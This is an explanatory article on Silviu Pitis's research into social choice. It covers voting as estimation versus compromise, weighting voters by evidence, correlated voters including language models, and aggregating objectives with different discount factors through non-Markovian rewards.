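# Silviu Pitis on voting, social choice and the aggregation of preferences

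## Voting as compromise and voting as estimation

Silviu Pitis is a computer scientist who studies which goals people should give AI systems and how to combine many people's goals into one. In *What do we want AI to optimize for?*, a 2024 University of Toronto profile, he says his primary research question has always been "What objective function do we want AI to optimize for?" An objective function is the quantity that a system tries to maximize. If the values are to come from society, he adds, someone has to decide whose values to include and how to weight them. Pitis graduated from Harvard Law School in 2015 and worked at a New York firm before turning to machine learning and a doctorate at Toronto. The University of Michigan's computer science division announced in *CSE welcomes six new faculty* that he would join as an assistant professor in autumn 2026.

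Questions about whose values count, and with what weight, belong to social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or opinions into one decision. An ordinal vote ranks the alternatives, and a cardinal vote gives each of them a number. Most familiar voting rules need only ordinal votes. Plurality counts only first places. The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in 1770, gives an alternative one point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it, and the highest total wins.

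Suppose five voters choose among A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Under plurality, A wins with three first places to B's two. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins with seven points to A's six. A has three first places, while B has two first places and three second places. Both counts are correct, so which winner is the right one depends on what the vote was for.

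### Two purposes for a vote

In *Objective Social Choice* (2020), Pitis and Michael R. Zhang, a fellow researcher at Toronto, distinguish two answers. In subjective social choice, the voters' own preferences define the best outcome, and the vote is a "collective compromise". In objective social choice, there is a true answer that each voter estimates with some error, and the vote is a "collective estimation". If the five ballots are a compromise, it matters that two voters would get their last choice if A won and none would if B won. If they are estimates, they are three opinions that A is best and two that it is worst, each to be weighed by its value as evidence.

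Their leading example of estimation is academic peer review, in which a senior reviewer combines several good-faith opinions of a paper. Another is a robot that takes feedback from several people, who have different backgrounds and can say only which of two behaviours they prefer. They also cite corporate governance, where different classes of stakeholder hold different voting power depending on the issue. This last example is weaker than it looks, because shareholders usually get votes for putting up money, and their unequal power is little evidence of who knows more. The economist Peyton Young gives a cleaner example in *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994), in which directors all want the firm to be profitable in the long run but disagree about which candidate for chief executive would make it so.

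Young makes the same distinction using different terms. "Relativists" trace disagreement to differences in values and look for a fair compromise, while "rationalists" trace it to mistakes about the merits and look for the truth. The rationalist position appeals to anyone designing a rule because it provides a clear goal. If some alternatives really are better than others, the rule should uncover the truth, a goal that Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka (2015) call "indisputable" in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*. Designers looking for a compromise first have to argue about what makes a compromise good.

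The same voting rule can serve both purposes. *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, treats voting as compromise. Each voter has a utility for each alternative, meaning a number for how much good it would do that voter, and the best choice has the highest total. If every voter's utilities are drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the Borda count maximizes the expected total given only the rankings. Borda can also be justified as an estimator, as explained below. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a general theorem that a voting rule maximizes total utility for some way of assigning utilities if and only if it is the best estimator of the truth for some pattern of voter error. It is therefore impossible to tell from the rule alone whether an electorate is compromising or estimating. The difference becomes apparent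 when someone proposes to count some votes more than others.

### Condorcet, Young and the maximum likelihood view

The estimation view goes back to 1785 and the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher. If one of two options is objectively better, and three voters judge independently and are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648 (0.216 that all three are right, plus 0.432 that exactly two are). With 101 such voters the probability is about 0.98, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. This only works if voters are right more than half the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, a majority of three is right with probability of about 0.35, and adding more such voters lowers it further.

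Statisticians now call this reasoning maximum likelihood estimation, which estimates an unknown quantity by choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. In Young's illustration, a hundred voters, each right 60 percent of the time, split 55 to 45 in favour of a over b. That split is about 58 times as probable if a is the better option as if b is, so the estimate is that a is better.

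With three alternatives, majority preferences can form a cycle. Young adapts an example from Condorcet in which sixty voters compare ways to reduce crime. More police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats more police by 35 to 25. Condorcet assumed that a voter judges any given pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. The probability of the whole vote, if a given ranking is true, therefore depends only on how many pairwise votes agree with that ranking, and it increases with that number. The order "sentences, training, police" is the estimate because it agrees with 104 pairwise votes (42, 35 and 27), and no other order agrees with more than 100. Condorcet went wrong when he tried to go beyond three alternatives. Two centuries later, Young found the general solution and showed that it coincides with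 a rule John Kemeny had proposed in 1959, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes.

The most likely ranking does not always put first the alternative that is most likely to be best. Condorcet thought that an alternative which beats every other by a simple majority is the most likely to be best, but Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, pointed out that Borda's rule sometimes gives a better estimate. The five voters from earlier are an example. A beats both rivals by three votes to two, and the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. If all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, the probability that an alternative is best is the sum of the probabilities of the two rankings that put it first. When the voters judge each pair correctly 55 percent of the time, B is slightly more likely than A to be best, but at 70 percent A is more likely. People who agree that they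 are estimating can therefore disagree about the winner because they disagree about how accurate the voters are.

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, which first appeared in 2005, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) take voting rules in common use and look for a noise model that would make each one a maximum likelihood estimator. A noise model states how probable each ballot is given the true answer. They find such a model for every scoring rule, meaning any rule that awards fixed points for each position on the ballot. In their proof, the probability of a ballot is proportional to 2 raised to the number of points it gives to the truly best alternative. When these probabilities are multiplied over all the ballots, the exponents add up to that alternative's total score, so the alternative with the highest score is the one that makes the votes most probable.

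The proof shows the assumptions behind each rule when it is applied to the five voters. With three alternatives, the plurality model has a voter put the best one first with probability 1/2, second with probability 1/4 and last with probability 1/4. In the Borda model these probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. A last place is therefore stronger evidence against an alternative than a second place under Borda, but not under plurality. Two of the five voters put A last. The ballots are twice as probable if B is best as if A is under the Borda model, and twice as probable if A is best under the plurality model. Anyone who thinks that voters seldom put the best option last has a reason to prefer Borda here.

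Some well-known rules have no such model behind them. In Conitzer and Sandholm's test, a rule that picks the same winner from two separate piles of ballots must also pick that winner from the combined pile, because an outcome that best explains each of two independent sets of evidence also best explains them together. The single transferable vote, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, fails this test. They construct two piles of thirteen ballots each, and alternative a wins in both. In the combined pile, a has eight first places against nine for each rival, so it is eliminated in the first round. The same rule does pass as an estimator of the full ranking. Copeland's rule, which scores each alternative by its pairwise wins minus its pairwise losses, fails for both winners and rankings.

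All these results assume that votes are independent once the true answer is fixed and that every vote follows the same error pattern, so no voter is more reliable than another. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without independence any rule counts as a maximum likelihood estimator, so the label would not distinguish between rules. Equal reliability makes the mathematics easier, but the assumption is usually false for a panel of reviewers.

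### The argument against equal votes

Anonymity is the rule that every vote counts the same, whoever cast it. For a compromise it is a natural requirement. For an estimate, Pitis and Zhang hold that diverse and better-informed opinions should count for more. Their argument, set out in steps, runs as follows:

- There is a true answer, and it does not depend on the votes.
- Voters differ in how much evidence they have about it.
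- Whoever combines the votes knows something about those differences.
- Equal weights therefore throw away information that would make the decision more accurate.

In Young's example, five members of a central bank vote on whether to raise interest rates, and all want to keep inflation under the same target. Two have been right 90 percent of the time and three have been right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, an equal vote gives the correct decision with probability 0.877, which is worse than letting one of the two strong members decide alone. Ignoring the three weak members is also suboptimal, since their opinions still carry some information. Under the optimal weights, each strong member has about 5.4 times the vote of a weak one, and the committee is right with probability 0.927.

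How much of this applies outside a bank depends on the premises. It is easiest to accept that a true answer exists when events will later reveal it, as they do with inflation. Pitis and Zhang say that in settings like peer review one can judge the quality of a decision in other ways, such as direct evaluation or later analysis. But two reviewers may disagree about a paper because one prizes novelty and the other rigour, so even in peer review, the leading example of the objective view, part of a disagreement can be about values. The same doubt applies to the robot. Its users' feedback is evidence about how to do a job well if they all want the same thing, but if one wants the kitchen cleaned quickly and another wants it cleaned quietly, the robot has to find a compromise.

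Voters differ in their evidence, but they also share some of it. Pitis and Zhang mention a panel in which two of three reviewers have the same main area of expertise, which is a good reason to give those two a combined weight of less than two full votes. Their model does not cover this case because it assumes that each voter draws independent observations, and they leave shared evidence to future work. Procaccia and colleagues think independence is plausible for the votes of computer Go programs but much less plausible for people, who talk to each other.

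The argument depends more than it seems to on someone knowing which voters are better informed. Pitis and Zhang call this knowledge auxiliary information, meaning whatever information a voting rule has besides the votes, and they accept that without it a rule should weigh every vote equally. False information can be worse than none. Suppose the bank misreads its records and gives the two heavy votes to members who are right only 60 percent of the time. The committee's accuracy falls to about 0.80, a larger loss than the gain the correct weights would have produced. The argument also assumes good faith, but voters have a reason to exaggerate their experience once it earns them votes.

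Pitis and Zhang warn against applying the argument to national elections, where they say the objective approach raises ethical concerns of fairness and may be inappropriate. They do not develop the point, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Citizens have interests in the result as well as opinions about it. Those with the most schooling or experience are not a random sample of the population, so giving them extra votes for their knowledge would also serve their interests. Many people also think that each citizen has a claim to an equal say, whether or not it improves the outcome.

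The gain in accuracy would probably be small there anyway. In Condorcet's setting, a very large electorate with equal votes is almost certain to be right. Procaccia and colleagues prove something similar for voters who influence one another. Under a mild condition on how much anyone relies on a single conversation, several rules that treat all voters alike, including the Kemeny rule, recover the true ranking with a probability that approaches one as the number of voters grows. This reassurance doesn't apply to a large electorate that has been listening to one misleading source. Still, unequal weights have most to offer on small panels, where the fairness objection is also weakest.

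In other cases, people dispute whether there is a true answer at all. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the "main metaphysical assumption" behind results like Condorcet's, and they note that it commits one to judging democracy by its outcomes and not purely by its procedures. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* defends a limited version of the assumption, that in at least some cases the purpose of a ballot is to identify which policy will best promote the public good. A ballot on sentencing combines a question of fact, such as which of three policies prevents the most crime per dollar, with one that is not obviously factual, such as how much crime prevention would justify a given amount of imprisonment. If officials gave extra weight to voters who know the research on crime, those voters' views about punishment would also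 get extra weight.

Pitis leans towards estimation even on questions of value. In the University of Toronto profile he speaks of an ideal of humanity that we hold at the back of our minds without really knowing what it is, and of the individual human "almost as a proxy" for it. Even if there is such an ideal, we can't check people's judgments of it the way we can check a central banker's forecast against next year's inflation, so nobody can compile the track record that would justify giving one person more weight than another. Experience might substitute for a track record, but someone would have to specify what kind of experience counts. Until someone does, Pitis and Zhang's reasoning about rules without auxiliary information supports counting everyone equally when deciding whose values an AI system should serve, even if that question has a true answer.

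## How much weight an informed voter should get

Deciding how many votes an expert is worth requires a measure of expertise. Pitis and Zhang take theirs from the multi-armed bandit, a standard machine learning problem in which a player can learn how good several slot machines are only by pulling their arms. Each alternative has a true quality. Each voter sees some number of samples, normally distributed around that quality, and averages them. Voters report either these averages or just the ranking they imply. The voting rule takes as input every vote and the number of samples each voter had of each alternative, but not the samples themselves.

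Voters differ only in how many samples they have. The samples are unbiased and no two voters share any, so more samples always mean a better opinion.

### From counts to weights

If voters report their averages, weighting each report in proportion to its number of samples gives the same result as pooling the samples. Suppose one voter's average for an alternative is 6 after 30 samples and another's is 9 after 10. The samples add up to 270, and dividing by 40 gives 6.75. Statisticians have long combined forecasts and experimental results this way, and Pitis and Zhang present it as a known result.

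With two alternatives, a voter might instead report only how much better one is than the other. That estimate is poor if the voter knows little about even one of them. If samples of both are equally noisy, and the voter has c1 of one and c2 of the other, the voter's weight is proportional to c1·c2/(c1+c2). A voter who saw 25 samples of each gets 12.5, and one who saw 1 and 49 gets 0.98. Pitis and Zhang conclude that voters who want as much weight as possible should sample both alternatives equally, but this is true only when the noise is equal. If samples of A have three times the standard deviation of samples of B, a voter with 40 samples gets the most weight by taking 30 of them from A.

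Their new results are about rankings. A voter who reports only that A is better than B leaves out the margin. The probability of that vote depends on the true gap between A and B, divided by the standard deviation of the voter's estimate of the gap. Pitis and Zhang write the log-probability of all the votes as a function of the gap and look for the gap that maximizes it. They could not solve the equation, but to pick a winner they only need to know whether the solution is above or below zero. They prove that the function is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards everywhere, so it can have only one peak. (If all the voters agree, it keeps rising in one direction.) The slope at a gap of zero therefore shows which side the peak is on. This slope is easy to compute, because each voter contributes an amount inversely proportional to the standard deviation of that voter's estimate. With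 equally noisy samples, the weight is

√(c1·c2/(c1+c2)).

The voter who saw 25 and 25 now gets a weight of 3.54, and the one who saw 1 and 49 gets 0.99. If three voters of the second kind disagree with one of the first, they lose by 2.97 to 3.54, but four would win. If they had all reported margins, the better-informed voter would have had almost thirteen times the weight of one of the others. With rankings the ratio is only about 3.6, because a ranking doesn't show how sure the better-informed voter has reason to be.

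*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) gives the usual weights for a choice between two options. A voter who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p/(1−p)), the logarithm of the odds of being right. These weights gave the strong members of Young's central bank 5.4 times the vote of the weak ones. If voters err independently and their accuracies are known, no other rule is right more often.

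The two formulas agree on hard questions. Berend and Kontorovich (2013) point out in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* that the log-odds are roughly proportional to p − 1/2 when p is near one half. In the sampling model, p − 1/2 is roughly proportional to the square-root weight when the gap is small. The formulas differ on easier questions. If the true gap is as large as the standard deviation of a single sample, the voter who saw 25 and 25 is right 99.98 percent of the time and the one who saw 1 and 49 is right 84 percent of the time. Their log-odds are 8.50 and 1.65, so it should take six of the latter to outvote the former, but the square-root rule requires only four. This difference would rarely change the result, because four voters who are each right 84 percent of the time will all be wrong less than once in a thousand votes. Pitis and Zhang accept that a maximum likelihood rule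 may not be the best one in practice.

The advantage of the square-root rule is that it doesn't require knowing p. Berend and Kontorovich study what happens when p has to be estimated from a track record. A voter who has been right three times out of three has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore infinite weight. For short records, they instead weight each voter by the estimated p minus one half, which is always finite but can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. Sample counts don't require a track record, although someone still has to find them out.

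### More than two alternatives

For longer rankings, Pitis and Zhang break each ballot into pairs. In each pair, the preferred alternative gains the square-root weight and the other loses it. An alternative's score is its total over all pairs and voters. To derive this, they treat a voter's pairwise judgments as independent, which they say is never true. A voter who puts A above B and B above C has to put A above C.

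The false assumption can produce a bad result even with a single voter who ranks every alternative correctly. In Pitis and Zhang's example, such a voter has one sample of the best of three alternatives and ten of each of the others. They say the rule will choose the second best, but with equal variances it chooses the best, which scores 1.91 against 1.28. The rule does choose the second best once the voter has more than 17 samples of each of the other two. With 20 of each, the best scores 1.95 and the second best 2.19. The best wins two comparisons, but they carry little weight because the voter has only one sample of it, while the second best wins a comparison that carries a lot.

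Their fix, which they call normalization, divides each alternative's score by the score it would have had if every voter had put it first. In the example with 20 samples, the best alternative now scores 1 and the second best 0.53. The drawback is that an alternative with little evidence behind it can reach the same maximum as one with a lot.

When voters name only their first choice, there seems to be no exact solution, and Pitis and Zhang try three approximations. One estimates the slope of the log-probability by simulation. Another, the "zero approximation", weights each vote by the square root of the number of samples the voter had of the chosen alternative. The third, the "lower bound", treats the first choice as the winner of a separate comparison with each other alternative and applies the weights for rankings.

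They also train a neural network to identify the best alternative without the independence assumption. It processes each voter's ranking and counts separately, adds up the results across voters, and turns the sum into a probability that each alternative is best. Because the results are summed, the order of the voters doesn't matter and their number can vary. They train the network on simulated elections in which the best alternative is known.

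### What the simulations found

Pitis and Zhang simulated 100,000 elections with 10 alternatives for each of five electorate sizes, from 3 to 300 voters. They drew each alternative's true quality from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each voter had between 1 and 50 samples of each alternative, with the number chosen at random. Each sample had a variance of 1,000 in the main test and 10 in an easier one. They measured regret, which is the true quality of the best alternative minus the true quality of the chosen one. Picking an alternative at random would give an average regret of about 1.54.

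The table shows average regret with 100 voters. The last two columns use the high variance but give the rules wrong counts. The "oracle" is the count-weighted average of the voters' numerical estimates, which aren't available to the other rules. "Borda, one weight per voter" multiplies each ballot by a simple function of the voter's counts, and Pitis and Zhang report whichever function did best.

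| Rule | High variance | Low variance | Counts off by up to 50% | A third of counts random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.2390 | 0.0030 | 0.2539 | 0.3492 |
| Learned rule | 0.2788 | 0.0065 | 0.2964 | 0.3131 |
| Pairwise, normalized | 0.2886 | 0.0050 | 0.2912 | 0.3080 |
| Pairwise, unnormalized | 0.2890 | 0.0064 | 0.2918 | 0.3079 |
| Borda, one weight per voter | 0.3270 | 0.0062 | 0.3281 | 0.3298 |
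| Borda | 0.3308 | 0.0068 | 0.3308 | 0.3308 |
| First choices, zero approximation | 0.6074 | 0.0077 | 0.6160 | 0.6524 |
| First choices, lower bound | 0.6224 | 0.0078 | 0.6260 | 0.7405 |
| Plurality | 0.6905 | 0.0086 | 0.6905 | 0.6905 |

At high variance, the normalized rule closes 46 percent of the gap between Borda and the oracle, and the learned rule closes 57 percent. A rule that gives each voter a single weight closes only 4 percent, probably because of how the experiment assigns experience. Every voter gets ten independent random counts, so most voters average between 21 and 30 samples per alternative, and hardly anyone is an expert or a novice overall. The pairwise rules gain by weighting each voter's comparisons according to how qualified the voter is to make them. The results are therefore weak evidence about a panel of one senior and two junior reviewers, where the differences are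 mostly between people.

Weights also matter less than what voters report on their ballots. Switching from plurality to Borda, which needs full rankings but no counts, cuts regret by more than half, far more than any weighting of first choices can.

The learned rule does best at high variance, where Pitis and Zhang trained it. At low variance it falls well behind the normalized rule, and with only 3 voters it does slightly worse than plain Borda (0.1767 against 0.1754). Similar networks sometimes transfer better. In *Learning to Elect*, Anil and Bao (2021) trained networks on simulated ballots to imitate standard voting rules, and the networks imitated them at least as well on real ballots about sushi, films and puzzles. But imitating Borda only requires reading the ballots correctly, while weighing evidence also requires information about how noisy it is, and Pitis and Zhang trained their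 network at only one level of noise.

The normalized rule barely changes if every count is off by a random amount of up to 50 percent. If a third of the counts are replaced by random numbers, it keeps a little over half of its advantage over Borda, while the oracle becomes worse than Borda. The oracle is affected more because an average based on one sample can be very wrong, and a false count of 50 gives it fifty times the weight it should have. The normalized rule reduces both problems, since a ranking limits how wrong a voter can be and the square root limits the extra weight from a false count.

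Pitis and Zhang say that their rules "consistently outperform anonymous rules, even when there is significant count noise", but their figures contain an exception. When a third of the counts are replaced, the lower bound rule does worse than plurality at every electorate size from 10 voters up. It relies on all ten of a voter's counts, whereas the zero approximation, which still beats plurality, uses only one.

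All of these elections come from the model that the rules assume, with normally distributed noise throughout, so they show only that the approximations work if the model is right. The paper has no real votes to test whether reviewers or robot owners fit the model. It is also unclear what would count as a sample in peer review, since a reviewer who has read two hundred papers in a field has not observed the submission in question two hundred times.

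### Voters who share evidence

Suppose ten voters have all seen the same ten samples of an alternative and an eleventh has seen 40 others. The rule for reported averages weights the ten as if they had seen 100 different samples between them, when they have seen only ten. The result has more than twice the variance of the eleventh voter's own estimate, so it would be better to ignore the other ten. Giving all eleven voters equal weight would be even worse, so sample counts do help, but the rule also has to account for which voters' samples overlap.

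Voters can also influence each other. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) reviews early work by Boland, Proschan and Tong, who modelled a group with an opinion leader no more competent than anyone else. For example, a thousand voters might each copy such a leader 30 percent of the time and otherwise use their own judgment, which, like the leader's, is right 60 percent of the time. About 72 percent of the votes are then right when the leader is right, but only 42 percent when the leader is wrong. The majority therefore almost always agrees with the leader and is right about 60 percent of the time, no more often than a single voter. Without the leader, the majority would almost never be wrong.

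Weighting voters differently doesn't help if they are always right or wrong together. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives this example, in which the group is exactly as accurate as one member under simple majority or any weighted majority. Language models can come close to this. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies predicted the stock market, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. By a standard formula, this made them worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, while a majority of independent models with the same accuracy would have been right 64.9 percent of the time.

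Where the dependence is weaker, information about who talks to whom can replace counts. *Inferring True Voting Outcomes in Homophilic Social Networks* (Doucette, Tsang and colleagues, 2020) assumes that people who talk are more likely to agree on a truth than on a falsehood, so its rule uses pairs of neighbours who agree as well as the number of votes. In simulations on a network from a Zambian tailor's shop, the rule beat majority voting by up to 37 percentage points. It performed poorly in strongly hierarchical networks because a few well-connected people could mislead everyone below them.

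### Where the counts come from

Pitis and Zhang's tests with wrong counts do not test dishonesty, because the errors are random and unrelated to how much a voter knows, whereas voters with the least evidence have the most to gain from lying. In the earlier example, two voters who saw 1 and 49 samples but claim 25 and 25 will outvote the honest voter who did see 25 and 25.

The square root offers some protection against exaggeration, since a voter has to claim four times as much evidence to double the weight. If everyone exaggerates by the same factor, nothing changes, and if everyone claims the maximum, the pairwise rule becomes the Borda count. The worst case is therefore a mixture of honest experts and dishonest novices. Honest voters with biased experience are just as dangerous. A voter with 50 samples from a slanted source gets a large weight, because the model doesn't account for bias.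 Weights based on counts can never be negative, whereas *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), which estimates the reliability of language models, allows negative weights for models that are bad enough.

One alternative is to test voters. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) proposes giving voters short assessments on the issue at hand and weighting their votes by the results, within fixed limits. It proves that such weights increase the average margin in favour of the right answer, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the right answer wins more often. Whoever writes the test also gains influence over the outcome of the vote.

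Another approach is to infer accuracy from the votes themselves. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimate the accuracy of several language models from how often they agree with each other, without an answer key, and then apply log-odds weights. With four models from 2024, this raised accuracy over a majority vote from 72.2 to 73.7 percent on predicting which of two answers a preference dataset marks as better, and from 89.3 to 90.4 percent on a multiple-choice exam, where the best single model scored 91.0 percent. The method can overrate models that make the same mistakes, because their agreement counts as evidence of accuracy. But when the researchers used eight models, including pairs from the same family, the weighted vote still beat the majority vote on all three of their datasets. This is better evidence for unequal weights than Pitis and Zhang's simulations,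 because the votes were real and could be checked against recorded answers.

The *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) cites Pitis and Zhang's paper. The recent work closest to theirs uses estimates of accuracy instead of sample counts, and these estimates may not need to be precise. In *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy* (2021), Halpern, Kehne and colleagues assume that only the order of the voters from most to least accurate is known. Their main rule goes down this list, keeps a running tally, and chooses the answer that has the largest lead at any point. If the votes in order are yes, yes, no, no, no, then "yes" wins because it leads by two after two votes and "no" never leads by more than one. With ten simulated experts who were each right between 50 and 70 percent of the time, this rule was right in 76.1 percent of cases. Using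 the exact accuracies gave 76.7 percent, and a simple majority with a special rule for ties gave 74.6 percent. Most of the benefit came from the order alone, which is useful because an organizer can often judge who knows more without being able to say how much more.

Halpern and colleagues also tested the rule on state polls from the 2016 American presidential election, assuming that newer polls are more accurate. They used it to predict whether a candidate would do better or worse in a state than that candidate's polling average there. With all the polls included, their rule was right for Clinton in 83.3 percent of states and the majority in 74.5 percent. Dropping the polls from before October gave most of the benefit of weighting polls by age, and the majority then did slightly better than their rule for Clinton, 88.2 percent to 86.3, and equally well for Trump.

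## Combining objectives that discount the future differently

The voter weights in *Objective Social Choice* apply to a single decision. An agent that acts for several people makes one decision after another, and those people may disagree about what they want and how much the future matters. A discount factor expresses this time preference as a number that multiplies value for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 if it comes the day after.

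Designers of AI agents usually use a Markovian reward, which depends only on the present state and action. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that when objectives have different discount factors, no Markovian reward can combine them and satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. The paper grew out of a workshop paper by Pitis, Bailey and Ba, *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, and the result also appears in his doctoral thesis, *Leveraging Structure to Represent Tasks in Sequential Decision Making* (2025). In the thesis abstract, he writes that general purpose alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, "may ultimately prove intractable", although he thinks breaking tasks into smaller parts is a way to make progress.

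### Harsanyi's theorem

Pitis starts from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each individual ranks risky options by expected utility, meaning the probability-weighted average of some numerical value, and that the group does too. It also assumes Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two options, so is the group. The group's value for an option x must then be a weighted sum of the individual values,

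V(x) = w₁V₁(x) + w₂V₂(x) + … + wₙVₙ(x),

apart from a constant that affects no choice.

Pareto indifference means that the group's value can depend only on the individual values. Expected utility also requires a coin flip between two options to be worth the average of their values, both to each individual and to the group. Judging an option by the value it gives the worst-off person violates this requirement. If one option gives two people 1 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 1, the minimum is 0 in both cases, but a coin flip between the options gives each person an expected 0.5, so its minimum is 0.5 instead of the required average of 0.

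Pitis and Zhang had already cited the theorem in 2020 to justify combining numerical estimates linearly. But the theorem does not determine the weights, and Pareto indifference alone allows negative ones. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, add conditions that determine the weights, including equal treatment of individuals. In one version, the planner rescales each person's values so that the worst possible alternative gets 0 and the best gets 1, then adds them up. They borrow an example in which four children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child were left to die. When each child's scale also includes their own death, the extra toy is worth almost nothing.

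The best-known criticism of Harsanyi, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that the quantities he sums need not be amounts of well-being. Suppose someone is indifferent between 25 units of well-being for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Their expected-utility values for 0, 25 and 100 units are then 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding these values counts a rise from 0 to 25 as much as a rise from 25 to 100, and the theorem gives a utilitarian no reason to accept this. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that "well-being" did not refer to one precise quantity before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise in this way.

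Pitis can stay out of that dispute because he needs only the weighted sum, whatever it measures. Peter Diamond's 1967 objection matters more to him. If two people need the same kidney and the group values either outcome equally, expected utility requires the group to be indifferent between giving the kidney to one of them and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, which gives them a reason to reject expected utility for the group even if they accept it for each person.

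The theorem also applies only when everyone uses the same probabilities. Two parties to a lawsuit may both prefer a trial to a settlement only because each expects to win, in which case their agreement is a poor guide to what is good for them. Philippe Mongin proved that when beliefs differ, a group generally can't satisfy both the Pareto condition and expected utility. Pitis suggests imposing the better-informed agent's probabilities on everyone. Like the estimation view of voting, this treats beliefs as more or less accurate, leaves people's tastes alone, and requires someone to know who is better informed.

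Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, note that discount factors play a mathematical role similar to that of probabilities, with dates in place of possible states of the world. But unlike a probability, a discount factor can't be checked against a record of what happened. Unless some ethical argument shows that one discount factor is right, a group whose members differ in patience has to compromise.

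### An agent that never starts work

Pitis uses procrastination to illustrate the problem. Each day an agent can play or work. Play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, while work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two objectives with equal weights. Always playing is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 and always working is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00. The best plan is to play once and then work, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20.

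The agent therefore plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. If it plans again tomorrow with the same equal weights, it faces the same problem and puts off work again. Although it makes no mistake in any single calculation, it plays every day and ends up with the plan worth 1.00, the worst of those just listed.

Different starting weights would change how much play is best. Peitler and Schlag's rescaling would divide the value of work by 3, because always working is worth 3 and always playing is worth 1. The best plan would then be three days of play followed by work. But an agent that restarts this plan every morning would also never do any work.

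### Why the discount factors must be equal

Pitis shows that the problem is not specific to this example. His main conditions are:

- **Expected utility and Pareto indifference.** These are Harsanyi's conditions, with objectives in place of individuals.
- **Dynamic consistency.** If one plan is better than another today and both begin with the same action, it is still better after that action.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The method of combination has to work for any set of individual preferences.

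Suppose the group also has a Markovian reward r and a discount factor γ. Objective i values an action and what follows it at rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ, where Vᵢ is the value of what follows. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group's value is a weighted sum of the individual values today and also tomorrow. Because the group's preferences can't depend on history, the weights are the same on both days. This gives

Σ wᵢ(rᵢ + γᵢVᵢ) = r + γ Σ wᵢVᵢ.

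If what follows improves by one unit for objective j and stays the same for the others, the left side rises by wⱼγⱼ and the right side by wⱼγ. If objective j has any weight, γⱼ must therefore equal γ. The same argument applies to every other objective, so they must all have the same discount factor.

The unrestricted domain condition guarantees that such a replacement exists. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which cites Pitis's theorem, shows that a conflict can arise even if everyone receives identical rewards. The condition may therefore be less of a weak point than it looks, even though real objectives often rise and fall together.

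In one example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. Expanding it would cost each of them $1 million once and raise their earnings to $6 million a year each. Alice's discount factor is 2/3, so she would expand immediately. Bob's is 1/3, so he would never expand. The sum of their discounted payoffs is $13.0 million if they expand now, $13.5 million if they never do, and $14.1 million if they wait exactly two years. If they reconsider every year with equal weights, they will always want to wait two more years, so they will never expand.

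### Letting the weights change

Pitis's solution is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, γᵢ, every day. An objective that starts with weight wᵢ has weight wᵢγᵢᵗ after t days. In the procrastination example, the weights after one day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. The table gives the value of each plan from that day on.

| Plan | Weights reset to 1 and 1 | Weights of 0.5 and 0.9 |
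|---|---|---|
| Work from now on | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Play once, then work | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| Play twice, then work | 3.18 | 2.56 |
| Always play | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With the new weights, the agent does what it planned to do the day before. The margin is only 0.02, but it grows from then on because play loses weight faster than work.

The group's discount factor is not uniquely determined. Dividing all the weights by the same number every day changes no decision, so a designer could also use weights of 0.56 and 1 on the second day. So no single number describes how patient the group is. For rewards that both objectives value equally, the group in this example discounts by 0.70 from the first day to the second and by about 0.76 from the second to the third. Over later days, this figure approaches 0.9, the discount factor of the more patient objective.

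The combined reward is non-Markovian because it depends on how much time has passed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward can express any expected-utility preferences over histories if it may depend on the entire history, but an agent might then have to remember everything. Pitis's scheme needs only one extra number per objective, its current weight. The reward becomes Markovian again if the designer includes these weights in the state. The theorem is therefore less of an obstacle to building such agents than its name suggests. It shows that a designer who leaves the weights out will get either an inconsistent agent or one that ignores some of the differences in patience.

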